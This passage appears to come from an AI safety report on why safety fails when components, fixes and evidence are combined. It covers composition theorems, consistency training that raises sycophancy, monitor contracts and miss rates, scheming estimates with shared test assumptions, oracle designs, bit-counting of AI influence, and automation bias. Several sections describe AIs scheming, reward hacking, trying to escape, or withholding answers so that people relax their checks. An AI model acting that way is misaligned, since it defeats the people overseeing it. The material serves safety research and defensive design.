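Some systems handle both secret and public information, and people who see only the public side should learn nothing about the secrets. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined whether such guarantees survive when people connect systems. He proposed generalized noninterference, a condition suited to systems that behave partly at random. In McLean's (1994) version, from *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, any secret input the system accepts must be able to occur with any public behaviour it can show, so someone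 who watches only the public side can never rule out any secret input.

The standard example uses two machines that count messages. Machine A receives secret messages from a user and exchanges secret messages with a partner machine. It sends a random number of messages. At the end of a run, a public screen shows whether the total number of messages that A sent and received is odd or even. On its own, A meets the condition. If the screen shows "even", the user may have sent any number of messages, because A may have sent an odd or an even number.

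Machine B works in the same way but exchanges messages only with its partner. It also meets the condition on its own.

When the machines are connected to each other, the user sends s messages to A, A sends a messages to B, and B sends b messages to A. A's screen shows whether s + a + b is odd or even, and B's screen shows whether a + b is. The two totals differ by s, so the screens show different results exactly when s is odd. For example, if s = 1, a = 2 and b = 3, A's total is 6 and B's is 5. If the user sends at most one message, to raise an alarm, anyone who can see both screens can tell whether the user raised it.

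Each machine's random messages hide the secret as long as nobody else counts them. Once the machines are connected, both count the same random messages, so the messages cancel out when someone compares the screens. If B sent its messages to somebody other than A, they would appear only in B's total, and comparing the screens would reveal nothing.

The direction of the messages matters in general. McLean finds that generalized noninterference survives when two systems run side by side or when one feeds the other. When each feeds the other, whether it survives depends on the systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives any connection without feedback, and gave a method for safely connecting systems with feedback.

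Stricter conditions survive feedback too, but they can rule out useful systems. Separability, for example, requires that any complete record of secret activity can occur together with any public behaviour. Machine A fails this because the full record of its messages determines what its screen shows. But a separable system can't let public events affect secret ones, so it couldn't log public events in an audit file that it sends out on a secret channel. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness, another condition that survives connection. Practical tools often enforce something weaker. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) shows that two systems can each meet the condition enforced by tools such as JSFlow and SPARK Examiner and still be insecure when they run together.

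McLean also shows that a component can follow its specification and still destroy secrecy. Suppose a specification allows a machine to display any number on its public screen, whatever its secret input is. Under that specification, seeing a number reveals nothing about the secret. But a program that always displays the secret input also follows the specification, and it reveals the secret completely. An AI given a component to build can choose any behaviour the specification permits, so the specification also has to rule out choices like this one.

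### Formal results on AI systems

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result for AI agents that combine their abilities. His model contains rules that apply only when several abilities are present. In the smallest example, two harmless abilities together produce a forbidden third. Two agents with one harmless ability each are therefore safe separately but unsafe when they combine them.

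The truthful model could fail in this way. The team ruled that the monitor's flags must never enter the reward rule. Suppose one AI agent can read the flags so that it can write weekly reports, and another can add questions to the training data. Neither can break the rule alone. But if they share their notes, the second agent can add questions like those that drew flags. The flags then shape the training without entering the reward rule.

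Spera acknowledges that his proof is very short, and logicians and security researchers already knew of similar failures. His more useful result is a fast procedure that works out everything a group of agents could do together. The procedure needs a complete list of the rules, though, so it can't find the problem unless somebody has thought of the rule about flags. Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools and found steps with joint requirements in 42.6 percent of them. So rules of this kind are common, but the figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous. Spera works for a company, and a provisional patent covers his method.

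In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), Franco and Gershenson imagine a language model agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and no general method can do that for every program. They also state that agents that people can prove safe individually may be unsafe as a group.

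Real computers have limited memory and time, so in principle people could check everything an agent might do. The amount of checking can be enormous, however. Suppose an agent's context, the record it acts on, holds L entries, each with B + 1 possible values. Someone who can only observe the agent's behaviour may have to examine

(B + 1)^L + L − 1

contexts. For 20 entries with ten possible values each, that is more than 10^20. The proof uses a harmless agent that passes through every possible context. If the tester skips one of them, another agent could behave identically everywhere else and run the dangerous program there. These are worst cases that Franco and Gershenson constructed for a proof, so they don't show that a particular trained model is this hard to check. They do rule out a method that works for every agent by testing a manageable number of situations.

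### Fixes that interfere with one another

The parts of a training pipeline all act on the same network, so a fix for one failure may make another worse. For this reason, Chen and colleagues had one agent work on ten failures together. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that teach a model to give similar answers to related prompts. The tests used 108 "model organisms", each deliberately trained to show one of four failures.

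One method trains the model so that its internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue matches its activity on the same prompt without the cue. Reward hacking fell in all 20 runs, by 55 percentage points on average. So did emergent misalignment, by 17 points on average. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, misbehaves more widely. But sycophancy rose by 19 points on average and fell in only two of 20 runs. Methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers had smaller effects, but also made sycophancy worse in about three quarters of runs.

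Africa and Mani think the difference comes from how stable each failure is. Reward hacking took many forms, so training for consistency tended to remove it. The sycophantic models, which agreed with users who got a sum wrong, followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. They were often sycophantic even without a misleading cue, so the training taught them to be sycophantic everywhere.

The team's own design could have the same problem. Its reward rule also trains for consistency, because it penalises answers that contradict the neutral one. If the neutral answer is false, the rule rewards the model for repeating the falsehood under pressure, and the monitor wouldn't flag it because the two answers agree.

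Each model in the study had one planted failure, so the runs don't show reward hacking falling and sycophancy rising in the same model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but barely changed in the version that had. The same models also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their average score for this rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs, though further training of almost any kind might have caused some of the increase. Africa and Mani advise developers to search for failures after consistency training as well as before it.

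Other fixes also have side effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that every intervention that reduced broad misalignment in its experiments also impaired some ability of the model. Blocking one pattern of internal activity during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, but also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour the training was supposed to teach. The paper also cites another team's attempt to steer a model away from a misaligned pattern during training, which raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent.

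### Contracts between the parts

Engineers make assembly safer by treating each part's interface, with its assumptions and guarantees, as a contract. McLean describes a version by the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. A part meets its specification if it behaves as required in every run where its surroundings respect the assumptions. In other runs, it may do anything. A theorem then lets people work out from the parts' specifications whether the assembled system meets its own.

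For the truthful model, the contracts might look like this:

| Part | May assume | Must guarantee | What could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set | The definition of a false report stays fixed | Every label fits the definition | Somebody revises the definition |
| Reward rule | The neutral answer is what the model believes | A false report lowers the reward by λ | Training makes the neutral answers false too |
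| Monitor | False reports resemble those in its trial | It misses at most 1 percent of them | Training changes which false reports remain |
| Release test | The model behaves as it will in use | The measured rate is accurate within a stated margin | The model recognises the test |

Contracts let the team calculate a limit on how often the whole system fails. Suppose the release test shows that at most 2.5 percent of answers are false reports, and the monitor misses at most 1 percent of those. Then at most 0.025 × 0.01 of all answers, or 2.5 in 10,000, are false reports that the monitor misses.

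The calculation fails if the second agent has been adding questions like those that drew flags. Suppose that before the extra training, 2,000 of 10,000 answers were false reports and the monitor missed 20 of them, or 1 percent. The new questions teach the model to avoid the kinds of false report that the monitor catches. Afterwards only 250 answers are false reports, so the model passes the release test. But the 20 that the monitor missed are probably still among them, which would raise its miss rate to 20 / 250, or 8 percent. Users would then receive 20 unflagged false reports per 10,000 answers, eight times as many as promised in the contracts.

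The monitor has not changed, and the model really has improved. The monitor stopped meeting its contract because the false reports no longer resembled those in its trial. The team could have discovered this by measuring the miss rate again on the newly trained model, and should do so after every round of training.

### Where contracts fail for trained networks

A contract for ordinary software can list the permitted inputs, for example whole numbers between 1 and 100. The monitor's contract relies on the word "resemble", and no program can check that. Its guarantee is statistical and applies to a particular mix of inputs. Franco and Gershenson suggest defining safety for agents the same way. An agent would count as safe if, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the chance of a dangerous request within a given number of steps stays below a chosen limit. Connecting the agent to something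 new changes its inputs, so the guarantee may no longer apply.

The theorem about specifications covers only properties that people can judge from a single run of the system, which leaves out some important ones. McLean points out that secrecy, for example, depends on what else the system could have done in the same circumstances. The team's definition of a false report also compares two answers, but a monitor that collects both can treat them as one run. The release test's assumption is harder to handle, because whether a model would have behaved the same way outside the test depends on a run that never happened.

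A programmer can usually change one module without affecting what the others guarantee, but training changes weights that many behaviours share, so a fix for sycophancy may invalidate an earlier result about jailbreaks. The team therefore has to test the assembled system after each change, with the monitor, tools and instructions it will have in use. With ten fixes, testing every combination would require 1,024 models. Adding the fixes one at a time and running all ten tests after each addition requires only 100 test results and shows which addition made a result worse, though a different order might give a different answer.

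Even a test of the whole system can miss a failure that a fix has hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the training, further training afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions the model sees during training. The remedies often removed the misbehaviour from standard tests, so a developer who saw only those tests would have thought the problem solved, but it returned when a prompt contained cues that recalled the bad training examples. The remedies still helped, reducing misbehaviour even when the cues were present, and the experiments were small and artificial.

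### Aligned parts, badly combined

Some researchers hope that a system assembled from aligned pieces will usually be aligned. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose a planner, an AI more capable than people, that divides hard tasks into pieces. A human-level AI, which people keep aligned with their changing values, solves and judges each piece. The planner then combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The proposal depends on what Mai and colleagues call the "part-to-complete generalization" hypothesis, that the complete solution will be aligned if the solutions to the pieces are.

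Their own example shows how it could fail. An AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It has three functions, each harmless: one asks a person for their preferences, one finds a restaurant that suits everybody, and one books a table. In the good version, the agent asks everyone, finds a common choice and books once. In the bad version, it books a table at every restaurant each person mentions and looks for a common choice afterwards. If four people name three restaurants each, it makes 12 bookings.

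A contract would have prevented this mistake. The booking function could assume that everybody has accepted the restaurant, and the agent would have to show this before calling it. Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how the planner may combine the pieces, for instance by banning loops inside loops, which would have blocked the 12 bookings. They also suggest having the planner summarise the complete solution so that the human-level AI can judge it, even if it can't follow every detail.

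Mai and colleagues also advise against making the pieces too simple, because the complexity then moves into how the planner combines them. The same is true when people delegate bounded subproblems. The smaller the questions, the more of the difficulty lies in joining the answers, which people have to do well. In their scheme, however, the planner decides both how to split the task and how to combine the results, so it holds most of the design authority.

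Mai and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent, by analogy with findings that a strong model can learn good behaviour from a weaker one's judgements. They present it as an untested assumption and call for experiments to test how far it holds. They also argue that the scheme would be hard to exploit, because a planner would have to satisfy many separate checks at once. The restaurant example weakens that argument, because the bad version satisfies every check on the individual parts.

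### Correct results and a wrong overall assessment

People assemble evidence as well as components, and use all of it to make an overall safety assessment, the final judgement of how likely a system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if every study behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new AI agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they show that scheming is very unlikely. But they might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is false, all ten could be wrong.

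According to Bowkis and colleagues, such links come from similar AI agents making the same mistakes, from biases that human reviewers share, and from methods and assumptions common to a field. Some links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. A group of results can be linked even though no two of them are correlated. With the counting machines, if the user is equally likely to send an odd or an even number of messages, neither screen alone reveals anything about the user, and the screens are unrelated to each other, yet together they reveal the secret.

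The links can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume, correctly, that current models can't deliberately influence their own training. If the next model can, all those papers stop applying at once.

A simple calculation shows how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own aim. It runs ten tests. An honest model always passes, and a schemer passes each test half the time. The model passes all ten. If p is the chance that a schemer would pass all ten, the chance that the model is scheming is now

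0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8).

If the tests are independent, p is (1/2)^10, or about 0.001, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests share a false assumption, for instance that the model can't tell a test from ordinary use, and that a schemer would then pass every one of them. In that case

p = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance of scheming is about 2.5 percent, a hundred times higher. The test results are the same in both cases.

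| Evidence (the model passes every test) | Chance that it is scheming |
|---|---|
| No tests | 20% |
| Ten independent tests | 0.02% |
| Ten tests with a 10% chance of a shared false assumption | 2.46% |
| Twenty tests with the same shared assumption | 2.44% |
| The ten tests, plus one that doesn't need the assumption | 1.25% |
| The ten tests, after work that cuts the chance of a false assumption to 1% | 0.27% |

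Doubling the number of tests barely reduces the risk, while adding a single test of a different kind roughly halves it. Research on the assumption itself helps most. With this many tests, the remaining risk is about a quarter of the chance that the assumption is false, so the result depends mostly on the team's estimate of that chance, which none of the ten tests measures. AI could make this mistake more likely, since it can easily produce hundreds more tests, and tests written by copies of one model are likely to share its assumptions.

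Bowkis and colleagues say that existing schemes for splitting up hard judgements don't solve this problem. In a debate, the final claim follows logically from the smaller ones, so they are easy to combine. But in an overall safety assessment, each smaller answer is a probability, and people can't combine them correctly without knowing how they depend on one another.

Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how uncertain claims depend on one another. Such a diagram would include the assumption behind the ten tests only if somebody had noticed it. People could instead ask an AI to select the few papers that matter most, which would make the links easier to see, but they would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also propose that an AI write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found, scored by how well another AI can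 predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would have less to read, but if all the original conclusions rest on one false assumption, the new studies could score well by reproducing the mistake.

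## How much narrow answers can still shape a design

McLean's machine displays its secret input and still follows its specification exactly, because the specification allowed more than people realised. Bounded questions can leave the same kind of gap. Whenever several answers would pass the acceptance test, the AI chooses which one enters the design, so it influences the result even though people wrote every question.

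### Counting the choices

People can measure this influence in bits. One bit is a choice between two options, so a choice among N acceptable answers is log₂ N bits. Suppose the team asks forty questions and each has eight acceptable answers. Each answer then carries 3 bits and all forty carry 120, which means that 8^40, or about 10^36, different designs would pass. If only one passing design in a billion billion suited some hidden aim, people choosing answers at random would practically never produce one, but an AI that supplied all forty answers and knew which combinations to aim for could produce one.

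Proving a fixed statement gives the AI the least influence of any work the team delegates, because the design uses only the theorem. The AI can still withhold a proof it has found, which gives it at most one bit of influence per lemma. The team might then drop a good monitor because nobody could prove its guarantee.

A sweep gives the AI slightly more influence over the design. People can rerun any result, so the AI can misreport its figures only within the margin they allow. If the results for three of the twelve values of λ are so close that misreporting within that margin could put any of them first, the AI can pick the winner from those three, which gives it about 1.6 bits of influence. If people compute the averages from a log that the AI can't edit, it loses that influence.

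Building a component gives the AI far more influence. If the data set has 5,000 questions and each has two acceptable wordings, the AI's choices amount to 5,000 bits, more than forty times the total from the forty questions.

### Choosing from a short list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two ways to restrict an oracle of unlimited intelligence. It assumes that the oracle's overriding goal is to escape and that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it, so without restrictions it would give such an answer.

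A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no". This prevents it from writing a persuasive message, but also from explaining its choice or suggesting anything people hadn't thought of. For example, it could pick the best of twelve values of λ, but it couldn't write a proof.

People can reward such an oracle without knowing the right answer. If they want to know which research project to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, compare the two later, and reward the oracle if its choice did better.

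An answer can make itself true even when an oracle must choose it from a short list. If the oracle names the share most likely to rise, investors may buy that share and push up its price. If it names the most promising of five research directions, that direction will probably get the most staff and so produce the most results. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

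Answers from a safe list can also become dangerous when combined. Suppose people are confident that no message of 5 bits can do harm, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise people to check each part independently before asking for the next. The forty questions raise the same problem, because each answer carries only 3 bits but the finished design reflects all 120 bits.

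For a similar reason, the oracle's reward must depend only on the current question, or it could spread a harmful plan over many harmless answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyzes a deliberately simple model in which an adviser earns approval in each round and its messages can make a person more likely to follow its later advice. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy never includes building up this reliance if a session lasts fifteen rounds, but does if it lasts sixteen. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, though it doesn't undo earlier steering.

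### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length but earns a reward only when nobody reads them. A random event E occasionally hides an answer from people. If R is the score for a correct answer, the oracle receives

R′ = I_E × R,

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. When E happens, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer. Manipulating readers therefore earns it nothing, and its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the prediction.

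Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for those people read.

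The design would suit a sweep better, because reading a prediction doesn't change how a training run turns out. The team could ask the AI to predict the false-report rate for each λ instead of training models to measure it. In one case out of twenty, picked at random, the team would train the models anyway, and a script would score the prediction without anyone reading it. The AI would then have no reason to skew its predictions to influence the choice of λ. The team would have to pay for training in those cases, and the AI would get feedback on only a twentieth of its answers.

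A data set is harder to handle this way because an automatic judge can reward only qualities that people already know how to test.

Despite these limits, people have found ways to use the design for research. In *Contest*, a 2019 post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask either oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle had it report what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves. One entry asked it to predict the best future posts on an alignment forum. A commenter objected that if a hostile AI arose in the meantime, it could write some of those posts, and the oracle would reproduce its messages in the present by predicting them accurately.

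Participants in the discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* doubted that anyone could build an automatic judge that a superintelligence couldn't manipulate. One reply was that the judge could be very simple, such as a program that measures the distance between the prediction and the outcome. Another participant pointed out that an oracle might try to escape to help later copies of itself. The design works only if the oracle pursues only its reward for the current question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that an oracle indifferent to the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that researchers don't yet know how to make one more likely.

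### Drawing at random among accepted answers

People can also choose an answer at random instead of leaving the choice to the AI. For example, they can ask the AI for eight acceptable answers and pick one at random. This removes the AI's influence only if those eight are the only acceptable answers. Otherwise the AI still decides which answers go on the list.

*How to safely use an optimizer*, a forum post, describes a stronger method. Before asking, people randomly choose a small part of all possible answers and accept only answers from that part. Suppose a component has 2^40 acceptable versions, and 2^10 of them would serve some hidden aim. If people keep each version with a probability of 1 in 2^20, about a million acceptable versions remain, but the chance that any of the dangerous ones remains is at most

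2^10 / 2^20 ≈ 0.001.

People can limit the AI's choice without listing the versions. They can use a hash function, a rule that turns any text into a number, and accept only versions whose number is, say, zero. In this example the AI's influence falls from 40 bits to 20. If people make the rule so strict that only about one acceptable version remains, the AI is in effect drawing an acceptable answer at random for them.

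The AI has to work harder to satisfy the extra rule. People also have to guess how strict to make it, because they don't know how many acceptable or dangerous versions exist. If the AI returns nothing, they may be tempted to relax the rule, and a hostile AI could withhold its answers until they do.

A random draw also doesn't remove a flaw that most acceptable answers share. A commenter on the post imagined an oracle that, without scheming, gives people a plan for curing cancer on rented computers. The plan stores its results in a database but doesn't include setting a password. Nobody asked for that precaution, and nobody remembers to take it. Outsiders then find the database and copy the oracle itself.

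The commenter added that a single bit could matter a great deal if the oracle used it to choose between two respectable databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL, because he considered MongoDB much more likely to be left open. Someone replied that one bit in the post's sense lets the oracle choose only between two complete plans that the random rule happens to allow. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the two does, compared with 50 percent for a single plan drawn at random. If the rule allows ten plans, which gives the oracle only 3.3 bits, the chance rises to 99.9 percent. An AI therefore needs very little influence to reach a common flaw, though it needs a lot to reach a rare design, so the team should look for common flaws itself and write its acceptance test to exclude them.

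### Asking separate systems

Barstad's suggestion of having several systems write the same module also limits what any one of them can decide. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, he adds that each copy of a system should have no information about what other copies have been asked to do, which makes it harder for them to coordinate. Comparing outputs works well for a question with one right answer but is less useful for a data set, since two honest systems would write different ones. The team could instead pick one of three systems' data sets at random, so that a single hostile system's data set would be used only a third of the time.

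Separate systems can also help measure how much freedom a test leaves. In *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform*, a scoring rule for arguments has "wiggle-room" if AIs can produce high-scoring arguments for contradictory conclusions. In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, Barstad suggests having AIs compete to expose it. The team could ask two AIs for data sets that pass every check, one to make the model as blunt as possible and the other to make it as evasive as possible. A large difference between the two trained models would mean the checks leave an important choice to the AI. A small difference would be only mildly reassuring, because a rule can have little wiggle-room and still consistently favour wrong answers.

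### Why the number of bits can mislead

Most of the 5,000 bits in the data set probably make no difference. But whether the release program opens every question with the same stock phrase is a single bit, and it could decide whether the model recognises the test. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) reports this kind of imbalance in 10,469 experiments that two AI agents ran on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The choice of architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in performance, and the settings within an architecture explained 6 percent. The proportions would differ for another task, but a team can use the same kind of analysis to find the few choices it should make itself.

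An honest AI can also steer a design if it has a consistent bias. Suppose each of the forty answers raises or lowers the false-report rate by 0.1 points. If the direction varies at random, the effects mostly cancel and the total change is typically about 0.6 points. If the AI always prefers the option that raises the rate, perhaps because that option sounds more polite, the rate rises by 4 points, even though the number of bits is the same.

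### Leanings in models' technical choices

Such biases are common. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models to start five software projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a fast trading platform. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, which is well suited to such work. The researchers also asked each model to recommend a language for each project, and in 33 of the 40 cases its top recommendation differed from the language it used most. A team therefore can't rely on an AI's advice to predict what the AI will build. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have strong leanings too.

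*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) examined small choices in web software, such as whether to identify records by whole numbers. Four coding agents, built on models from two companies, made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs, so asking a second company's system would almost never have produced a different choice. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked on post-training, which is much closer to what the team wants to delegate. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source of training data, and none had compared it properly with another source. They used only 27 of the 447 available data sets, and attempts to make them diversify failed.

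Models also favor particular research ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked models to pick novel combinations of research topics. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what a neural network has learned, appeared in 43 percent of Claude's combinations and 26 percent of Gemini's, more than any other topic for either model. None of these studies tested whether shared leanings make a system less safe, and many of these leanings, such as how models number records, are probably harmless.

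People can override an AI's leaning if they know about it. When the existing code in *Precedent or Intent?* did the opposite of the agents' default, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. The truthful model's team could write the data set's first fifty questions itself, but an AI might copy their style and still follow its own leaning on anything the examples don't settle.

Leanings can also change during a project. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites their finding that the recommended libraries shifted when a release introduced a new model, but not when it changed only the surrounding software. Their firm, Amplifying, later repeated the requests with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and reported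 that these models more often wrote a feature themselves instead of choosing an existing product. A team that switches to a newer model halfway through may therefore get different choices from the same forty questions.

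## When people approve designs they no longer understand

A team can override an AI's leanings only if somebody on it understands the design well enough to want something else. Otherwise the team may keep its right to reject any answer and still approve all of them. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control a company's board, for instance, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

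### How an adviser comes to decide

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal chooses one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that nobody would pick a project blindly. The principal studies them and, with probability E, learns what each is worth. If she succeeds, she picks her favourite, whatever her adviser recommends. The adviser also studies them and, with probability e, learns what each is worth and recommends his own favourite. If the principal has learned nothing, she accepts his recommendation because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. The adviser therefore effectively decides in a share (1 − E)e of cases.

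Suppose the principal is a design team and the adviser is an AI with e = 0.9. If the team knows enough to choose for itself 60 percent of the time (E = 0.6), the AI decides in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 percent of cases. If E falls to 0.1, the AI decides in 81 percent of cases, even though the rules are the same and the team can still reject any recommendation.

The model also gives a reason for E to fall. The principal's expected payoff is

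EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where B is the value of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she expects from the adviser's favourite, and g(E) is what it costs her to learn. She studies until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

g′(E) = (1 − αe)B.

She checks less if her adviser is better informed (higher e) or if she trusts him more (higher α). With the simple cost function g(E) = BE²/2, the condition becomes E = 1 − αe. If e = 0.5 and α = 0.6, she studies until E = 0.7, and the adviser decides in 15 percent of cases. If e and α both rise to 0.9, E drops to 0.19 and the adviser decides in 73 percent.

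This is rational, because her expected payoff rises from about 0.55B to 0.83B. But the gain depends on her being right about α. If she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.1, she gets about 0.24B, less than half of what she got with the weaker adviser. A team whose AI may be hiding its aims can only guess at α. The model also assumes that α is positive, but such an AI might recommend something worse than doing nothing, so the team should refuse any recommendation it doesn't understand.

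Overload and urgency also lower E. With the same total effort, a principal who supervises twice as many advisers learns half as much about each one's projects. Aghion and Tirole model urgency as a product that will soon be obsolete. The less time the product has left, the sooner the principal stops checking, and if she trusts the adviser enough, she doesn't check at all. An adviser whose aims differ from hers may gain by delivering his proposal late. A design team racing a competitor is in much the same position.

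A firm may still benefit from losing some control, because subordinates investigate more when they expect to get their way. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of an AI.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Psychologists have studied this kind of trust since the early days of cockpit automation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of checking carefully oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, divides the resulting errors into the usual two kinds. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when nobody looks for false reports that the monitor failed to flag. In a commission error, they follow a wrong recommendation, such as a value of λ when the training logs contain clear evidence against it.

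*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review that concentrates on healthcare, found that most research shows clinicians performing better overall with decision aids, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors the aids introduce. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. The bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. This is relevant to a team that asks an AI whether its data set has any problems and is told that it has none.

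*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

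Those suggestions did not come from a real product, so the figures measure how people respond to what they believe is AI advice. Results elsewhere are milder. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which suggests they caught most of the errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias while using a leading language model, even when the model was wrong. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports conflicting evidence on experience. Confident experts rely on machines less, but familiarity with a tool can lead people to doubt their own instincts.

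Some remedies have worked in flight simulators. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, reports that people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions. People also did better after instructors explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. Crews were as prone to the bias as individuals. If design teams behave like flight crews, giving one person responsibility for an answer may help more than adding a second reviewer.

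### Learning less while the AI does the work

A reviewer also needs the skill to check an answer, and people usually acquire that skill by doing the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

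The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent (InfoQ, 2026). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. A gap this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 100. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although four people in the other group ran out of time. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most when AI-written code goes wrong.

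The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
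| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people in the last three groups scored about as well as those who had no AI, or better. The groups were tiny, though, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may have learned more. The two who scored 86 percent had let the AI write their code, just like the four who scored 39 percent, so a manager who looked only at the finished programs would have had trouble telling them apart.

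The trial tested beginners for about an hour, so it doesn't show whether experts lose skills they already have, or how either group would do after months of practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) notes that results in controlled studies vary substantially with how people interact with the AI, and that nobody has shown that skills have eroded across a whole population. Current data can't show whether this has happened because they record what people produce with AI, not what they can do without it.

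### Reviewing twice as much

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

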